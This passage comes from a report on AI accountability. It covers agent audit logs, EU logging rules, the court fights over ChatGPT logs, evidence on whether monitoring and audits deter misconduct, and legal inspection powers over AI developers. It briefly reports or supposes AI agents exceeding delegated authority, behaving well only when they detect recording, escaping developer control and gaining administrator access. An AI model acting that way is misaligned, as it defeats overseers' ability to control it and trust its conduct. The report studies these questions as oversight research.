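An investigator can now easily see that Ana allowed €3,000, the assistant passed on €5,000, and the sub-agent stayed within the limit it received. Whoever built the assistant has to explain why it could hand over more authority than it had. The investigator can use the task number to find the assistant's entries, which should show what it did with Ana's instruction and which version of the model it was using. If the sub-agent presents a credential that names both itself and Ana, the supplier can record the same facts independently.

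The fuller log also contains more about Ana. A record of buying office chairs is harmless, but people may ask the same kind of assistant to buy medicine or find a divorce lawyer.

### The European logging duties

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It mostly leaves open which fields to record, but for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the logs must at least include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

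Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

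Ana's purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so neither duty would apply to it. Six months is also short for harms that emerge slowly. Cloudflare took a year and a half to learn of the unauthorised certificates for its own address, and a rejected job applicant may need even longer to find out that a program's bias was the reason.

### The ChatGPT conversations

Keeping logs for longer is dangerous because it gives whoever holds them power over the people they describe. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of the agents is close to a record of their users. It may even be easier to compile, since the data passes through a few deployers. A government or a deployer could use it for surveillance.

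A copyright case has forced judges to weigh users' privacy against the need for evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations filed their own suits. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations to study how the chatbot used news articles and how often it attributed false statements to the Times.

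In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By 13 May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve those chats. That day Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered supposedly temporary chats, as well as paying business customers' outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

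OpenAI told the court that the order made it break legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It complained in a later filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that users could no longer control whether it kept their conversations. Wang declined to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, declined to overrule her.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone in Ohio who deleted a conversation in July 2025 therefore can't assume it is gone. OpenAI must also keep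 saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the plaintiffs named.

A separate dispute concerned conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The plaintiffs wanted 120 million of them, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI then proposed to search this anonymised sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

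OpenAI objected that each log held an entire conversation, and compared this to overhearing a whole private discussion when a five-second clip would do. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026), Stein replied that users had submitted their data voluntarily, that OpenAI legally owned the logs, and that a court need not choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence. The first reason is much weaker for the chats OpenAI had saved under the earlier order, because many users had asked for those chats to be deleted.

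In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). They also alleged that even before the lawsuit OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own analysis (Сизов). In August OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New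 York Times*, 2026).

The plaintiffs had a good reason to want the full sample. To work out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, they also needed the conversations in which it didn't, and they couldn't trust a rate calculated from a sample the defendant chose. If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, OpenAI found a way to study its users' chats when that served its own purposes. But none of this weakens the privacy claim of the users, whose conversations were evidence in a lawsuit about OpenAI's conduct.

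### Limiting who can read the log

The simplest protection is to delete records sooner, since nobody can leak or subpoena a conversation that no longer exists. But early deletion also helps a company with something to hide, and a court order can suspend it, as the preservation order did. A better rule would keep some parts of a record longer than others. Ana's employer could keep the permissions, tool calls and amounts for years and delete the text of her conversation after a month. If Ana disputed the €3,000 limit after that, though, nobody could check what she had typed.

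The logs could also be stored outside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. An outside custodian could stop the operator from browsing the logs or quietly deleting them, which would help both privacy and accountability. OpenAI had to keep the conversations it saved under the May order separate, but it still held them itself. However, a custodian would be another target for hackers and subpoenas, and someone would have to supervise it.

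Chan and colleagues also propose releasing identifiable records only to someone who shows a compelling need, possibly with an independent adjudicator's approval. Such a rule resembles a search warrant and suits an investigation of one person or one purchase. It suits the Times case poorly because the plaintiffs suspected OpenAI rather than any particular user, and they needed a broad sample. In such cases, an independent expert could analyse the logs where they are stored and release only the totals. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself, but that search would not have been independent.

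The privacy objection is weakest where the log covers the operator's own conduct. A company can record every change to a system prompt, every switch of model version and each time an employee opened a user's conversation, while storing hardly any of the users' words. Employees have privacy interests too, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* includes workers' actions among the things that auditors may see without needing to. But it makes sense to log operators more closely than users, because an employee who opens a stranger's conversation is using power over someone else, and most chatbot users are not.

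That rule is harder to apply to AI agents, because a detailed log of the agent that bought Ana's chairs also records Ana's activity in detail. The company that runs the agent could still keep a full record of the permissions it granted and the instructions it added, and apply the shorter retention and stricter access rules to Ana's requests.

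## Do people behave differently when they are recorded or audited?

Hospital staff, like staff at chatbot companies, can open strangers' private records. Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre detected 444 medical staff opening the files of patients they were not treating. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, used these cases to test a warning email. On the night they were detected, 219 of the employees got an email saying that they had opened a record for no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates patients' privacy. The other 225 got no email.

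Of the employees who did not get the email, 90 (40 per cent) made further unauthorised accesses, a total of 326. Of those who got it, four did so, once each. Over the seven months, employees averaged 2.45 unauthorised accesses each without the email and 1.02 with it. The difference is 1.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.01 to 1.85.

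The software recorded both groups in the same way, so logging alone did not stop two in five of the unwarned employees from looking again. The email told people that their access had been noticed. The medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, but the staff who got the email had no reason to expect that. Almost all the repeat offences, 313 of the 326, involved the same patient as the first, so most of these employees were probably curious about one particular person.

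The trial's title calls it nonrandomised, but the text describes the employees who got the email as "randomly selected". The description of the statistics mentions hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with the trial and presumably come from another paper. Nick Culbertson, one of the three authors, was chief executive of Protenus, which HIPAA Journal describes as a healthcare compliance analytics firm. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists Protenus as the sponsor. The difference between 2 and 40 per cent is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one hospital and from people with a commercial interest in the result. The trial also covered only staff who had already looked once, so it doesn't show that a log deters the first look.

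*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of staff at a medical centre in Taiwan. The more closely employees thought their computers were monitored, the less their intention to follow the rules depended on how certain they thought punishment was. This complicates the deterrence condition, which multiplies the chances of detection and punishment and so implies that closer monitoring should make punishment matter more. But the survey used a convenience sample and measured only intentions, and people who intend to follow a privacy rule may still break it.

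### Police body cameras

A police officer may be able to decide when a body-worn camera starts recording, whereas the hospital's software ran whether or not the staff wanted it to. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) analysed ten randomised trials in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* to find out whether this discretion matters. On average, cameras had no effect on how often police reported using force, but force fell at some sites and rose at others. An earlier report on the same project, *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (2016), found that officers with cameras were assaulted more often.

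Ariel and colleagues had specified in advance a comparison of results by how much discretion officers had over switching the cameras on, and they concluded that this discretion drove the increases in force. They recommend that officers start recording early in an encounter and tell the suspect they are recording. This makes sense because a recording that starts late can leave out whatever provoked the violence, and producing a camera in the middle of an argument may make it worse. However, the researchers randomised only the cameras, not the discretion. Officers who ignored the recording rules may have differed in other ways from those who obeyed them, perhaps because they worked in rougher places. The finding about discretion is therefore less secure than the finding that cameras made no difference on average.

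A later, much larger trial followed 2,224 Washington, D.C. police officers for at least seven months after half of them, chosen at random, had received cameras (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints, other police activities and court outcomes.

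The Lab @ DC, the city government's research team, thinks the cameras may have made no difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a few incidents, too rare to show up in an average. Officers without cameras may also have behaved better when a colleague nearby was wearing one, which would hide an effect by improving both groups. The police data leave out any use of force that nobody reported, as the Association for Psychological Science notes in its account of the trial.

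Other trials have been more encouraging. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates one camera programme "promising" because it reduced the use of force, though not complaints. Other police departments can't count on the same result. A recording makes misconduct easier to prove if somebody watches it, but a department can buy cameras without requiring supervisors to review the footage or punish anyone.

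### Village roads in Java

In an audit, somebody comes to examine the records and the work. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. In 283 of the villages, in subdistricts picked at random, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at an open village meeting.

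Receipts are a poor guide to theft, so Olken measured it by examining the roads. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He also built four short test roads, without any theft, to find out how much material is normally lost during construction. He then calculated missing money as the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost.

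About 28 per cent of the road money was missing in villages without the announcement and 19 per cent in villages with it. The table gives the reduction in percentage points, calculated in three ways. The p-values in brackets are the chance of a difference at least this large if audits had no effect.

| Spending measured | No adjustment | Adjusted for engineering team | Compared within groups of similar subdistricts |
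|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 8.5 (p = 0.058) | 7.6 (p = 0.039) | 4.8 (p = 0.123) |
| Road plus culverts, walls and similar works | 9.1 (p = 0.034) | 8.6 (p = 0.022) | 9.0 (p = 0.008) |

The low figure of 4.8 comes from a method that effectively discards 13 of the 50 groups, because in those groups either every remaining village faced an audit or none did. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight points. The first estimate in the table is compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 17 points.

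Most of the effect seems to have come from expecting an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and an earlier visit from the auditors during construction made no significant difference.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, mostly with paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. In one case there was no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The share of money missing fell furthest, to about 6 per cent, where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to lose from a public scandal. This result fits the deterrence condition better than the Taiwanese survey does.

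Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some villages with an anonymous comment form attached. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither version cut missing money by more than about three percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Invitations alone did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because workers came to defend their own pay. They did not reduce losses of sand, rocks and gravel, which together made up most of the cost.

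*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) builds on Olken's experiment and finds that inviting villagers to take part reduced missing money only where no audit was planned. The paper argues that the average result hides this difference. Villagers may have seen less reason to check the accounts if the government was going to do it.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Olken's villages each built one road, so his experiment can't show whether an audit has a lasting effect. Researchers could test this in Brazil, where the federal comptroller began in 2003 to choose municipalities for audit by public lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine how the mayor had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others in the same lottery that had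 been audited before. Because the draw was random, the earlier audit should be the only systematic difference between them.

Avis and colleagues found that, across 983 audits between July 2006 and March 2013, municipalities with a past audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption than those without one. The standard error was 2.8 points, which gives a likely range of roughly 2 to 13 per cent. They found no clear change in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food supplies.

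The 8 per cent fall in Brazil and the fall in Java, where missing money dropped by about 30 per cent of its original level, measure different effects. The Javanese officials knew that auditors were coming, while both groups of Brazilian mayors faced the same chance of being drawn for an audit, on average 1.3 per cent in each lottery, so the Brazilian figure measures the after-effect of a past audit. It is probably also an underestimate, because mayors who had never been audited could hear about audits in neighbouring municipalities. Each audited neighbour reduced corruption by another 7.5 per cent in municipalities with an AM radio station, but audits of neighbours had no detectable effect in places without local media.

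A different Brazilian experiment, which Avis and colleagues summarise, is more like Olken's. In May 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

Mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. A past audit raised the likelihood of a police crackdown or a conviction by about 20 per cent, and Avis and colleagues' model attributes 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to the expected legal consequences. That share is much less certain than the 8 per cent fall itself, because the model relies on several assumed values and the direct comparisons between mayors who could run again and mayors who couldn't were too imprecise to show whether the courts or the voters mattered more.

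The audits had less effect on the officials who worked under the mayors. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found only one short-run improvement among municipal bureaucrats, in their managerial practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call the limited effect surprising because Brazilian law also provides for potentially severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats.

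Predictable audits may also become less effective over time. In Puerto Rico, according to Avis and colleagues, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption in the short run, but the improvement faded in later rounds. Politicians in Brazil, by contrast, could not predict their audits.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the government. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

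*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. To a regulator reading the reports, the industry would have appeared nearly always compliant, by a narrow margin.

The researchers then tried a different arrangement for two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies went back to check a random sample of the reports, and according to 3ie (2019), the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy in the second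 year. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke pollution limits. The plants also cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues had changed only the auditors' incentives, so the plants must have been responding to the prospect of an honest report. The drop in pollution is stronger evidence than the improvement in reporting, because pollution is what the audits were supposed to control.

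But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central pool removed their reason to please the plant, while the repeat visits and the bonus gave them a reason to climb the chimney and take a proper reading. A reformer who copied only the payment rule might get independent auditors who still didn't take proper readings. AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators create much the same conflict of interest as the old Gujarat system.

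### Conduct outside the audit

People who expect an inspection can also shift their misconduct to things the inspectors won't check. Olken found signs of this in village road projects in Java, where auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, given that on average 30 per cent of the households surveyed had someone working on the road.

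Olken doubts that officials worried about an audit hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Villagers with many social ties should have been equally trustworthy, but their chances of being hired did not rise significantly. The relatives of village officials were also more likely to be in the better-paid jobs. Olken calls this evidence of nepotism suggestive and far from conclusive. If it was nepotism, it still cost the village less than stolen gravel, because the people hired did at least some work for the money.

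Avis and colleagues looked for the same displacement in Brazil and did not find it. Mayors who had been through an audit did not switch between embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices, or move spending into areas where corruption was less common. If mayors had learned what to hide, auditors returning to the same areas of spending should have found less corruption there, but they didn't. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and Avis and colleagues concede that they can't rule out displacement completely. They point out that the comptroller changed which programmes it audited from one lottery to the next, so a mayor had no obvious safe place to move the money.

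The hospital trial couldn't have detected this kind of evasion. An employee who got the email could have asked a colleague on the patient's ward to open the file, and the software would have recorded a legitimate access. Officers who control their own cameras can evade scrutiny even more easily, by not recording. Inspectors can make evasion harder by varying what they examine and announcing it late, as the Brazilian comptroller did, but they need access to more than they usually examine.

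### Application to AI companies and agents

The hospital result is the easiest to apply to an AI company, at least for employees who read users' conversations without a reason. The people, the temptation and the access log are similar, and an automatic email costs almost nothing. But the hospital wanted the snooping to stop, and a company that benefits from what its staff find in users' data has less reason to send the email.

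The Gujarat plants are a better comparison for the conduct of an AI company itself, because they were businesses that profited from false reports. The reform there worked partly because the law set a numerical limit on emissions and a second team could return to the same chimney and measure again. An inspector who asks whether an AI company gave its executives secret privileges, or hid a dangerous test result, often has no number to check and no way to repeat the measurement. Random assignment of auditors worked in Gujarat because any qualified auditor could measure smoke at any of hundreds of plants. It is harder with AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models and few people are able to assess them.

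The effects in Brazil depended partly on police and courts that the mayors did not control. A regulator that copies the audit lottery without comparable legal backing would probably see smaller effects. A large AI company can also afford better lawyers than the mayor of a small town, and the audit trials provide little evidence about people with that much power to resist.

None of these experiments tested an AI agent, which has no election or job to lose. An agent might ignore being recorded, or behave well only when it detects the recording. A developer would have to test this on the agent itself, and again after retraining, because the new version may respond differently.

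## Who has a legal right to inspect AI systems, and what can they demand?

The government auditors in Java and Brazil did not need the consent of the people they audited, but most people who want to examine an AI company need its consent. When a company invites an evaluator in, it sets the terms and can end the arrangement. Inspection is compulsory only if a law or court order requires the company to cooperate and somebody can penalise it for refusing.

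By December 2026, the European Commission had the broadest power to compel inspection of the most capable AI models. Three US states required developers to publish safety documents and report accidents, but only Illinois required yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. Anyone who sues a company can also force it to disclose evidence, and lawsuits have so far opened more of OpenAI's records to inspection than any of these state laws.

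### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and AI agents. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models. For the evaluation, it can demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can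 tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, even if nobody proves the model was dangerous. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

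The Commission sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

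Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request unanswered if it concerns one of the finished AI systems that the Commission also oversees, though it risks a fine if it replies misleadingly. But the August letters concerned models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer a request about a model, so a recipient who treated the letter as optional would be taking a considerable risk. The news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing replies, and pointed out that a request does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

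Articles 91 to 93 don't mention entering a developer's offices or questioning its staff. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, gives the Commission those powers, but only over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Commission officials can inspect company premises, ask staff to explain how an algorithm works, and order access to databases. In January 2025 they demanded internal documents from X about its system for recommending posts.

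The same Act requires platforms to let qualifying outside researchers study public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for example by scraping, and that X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of those who applied for access. The fine also covered a misleading verification badge and an inadequate public archive of advertisements. X has challenged the decision in court.

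That case took two years from the opening of proceedings to the decision, a long time for researchers to go without data about a platform that changes every month. The Commission opened another investigation of X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images from Grok appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It could use the platform law because Grok is built into X. Its powers under that law don't cover a chatbot that isn't part of a designated platform or search engine.

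### Illinois orders an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is complying with the law's safety requirements.

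The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, so the auditor will probably miss things when reconstructing a year of safety decisions from memory.

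The audit also mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. The law requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but lets it choose the thresholds and precautions. An auditor can report that a developer broke its own rules, but a developer whose rules are too lax can still pass.

The state learns less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency. If either asks for the report, the law again provides for access with redactions. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full text for as long as the model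 is in use plus five years, which could help a court later.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. The first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. In the deterrence condition, s is $1 million, so even if detection and punishment were certain, the law would not deter a first violation worth $2 million to the company. The penalty clause doesn't mention withholding documents from an auditor, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without them is not the one the law requires.

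Large developers may comply anyway to protect their reputation or their relations with the state. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supported it and sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, because an auditor judging whether a precaution was adequate has no equivalent of the smoke limit in Gujarat. But a state standard for precautions would address this better than having no audit.

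### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but probably no audit. WTOP News reports that the Act requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in New York or California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares Illinois's law with New York's amended text, also treats the audit as distinctive to Illinois. The law firms are more likely to be right, because New York amended its Act after passing it and WTOP may be describing the earlier version.

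California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The remaining requirements include published frameworks and reports of critical incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the threshold for reporting is high. Illinois copied much of the definition of a critical incident, and developers there must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not meet that test, though it might qualify under another clause about models that deceive their developers.

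In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. Senate Bill 813 sets up certification for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive summarises both). Neither requires developers to give auditors access. The office of Senator McNerney, the author of Senate Bill 813, calls its framework voluntary. Senate Bill 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to certify verifiers. In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom told officials to publish the criteria for applicants by 1 May 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

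The same order asked four experts whether to go further. In their report of 18 November 2026, they recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to license auditors, have the power to order an emergency shutdown, and consider assigning evaluations itself so that companies no longer pick their auditors. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

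The proposal to assign auditors has better evidence than most of the others on the list, since random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. It may be needed for AI too. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry law, says evaluators tell her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic also supports, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

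The experts' recommendations are not law, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. At the federal level, there is only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026) reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary. Trump calls it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

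### Suing for the evidence

A lawsuit creates a right to inspection even if no AI law provides one. In American courts, a process called discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant documents and data, answer written questions and send employees to testify under oath. A judge can penalise a party that refuses, for example with a fine or by treating a disputed fact as proven. The New York Times used discovery to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI did not want to give up.

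California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, may now get a similar opportunity. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", given the testing environment OpenAI chose. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

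Bonta had some of OpenAI's information before he sued. His office had served an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them.

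OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports about the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently. Orders to change its practices would matter much more to the company, and so might the documents and testimony that come out during the case.

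Discovery has serious limits as a means of oversight. It comes after the harm, and the plaintiff needs enough evidence to bring a plausible case before getting the rest. Requests must be relevant to that case, so Bonta could not use discovery to examine anything he wanted at OpenAI. Companies can also ask the judge to keep the evidence they provide confidential, and a settlement can end the process before the public learns much.

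The table compares these rights as they stood in early December 2026.

| Basis | Who may inspect | What they may see | Penalty for refusal | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, information, the model, source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission | Large platforms' documents, premises, databases and algorithms | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties | August 2023 for the first platforms |
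| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers | Internal data needed to study large-scale risks | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | October 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
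| Court discovery | The opposing party | Relevant records, data and sworn testimony | Whatever sanction the judge imposes | Once a suit is under way |
| **Voluntary** | | | | |
| California SB 813 | A certified verifier | What the developer agrees to show | None | January 2027, with certification due by January 2028 |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | What the company agrees to show | None | September 2026 |

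### Queries, internals, documents and staff

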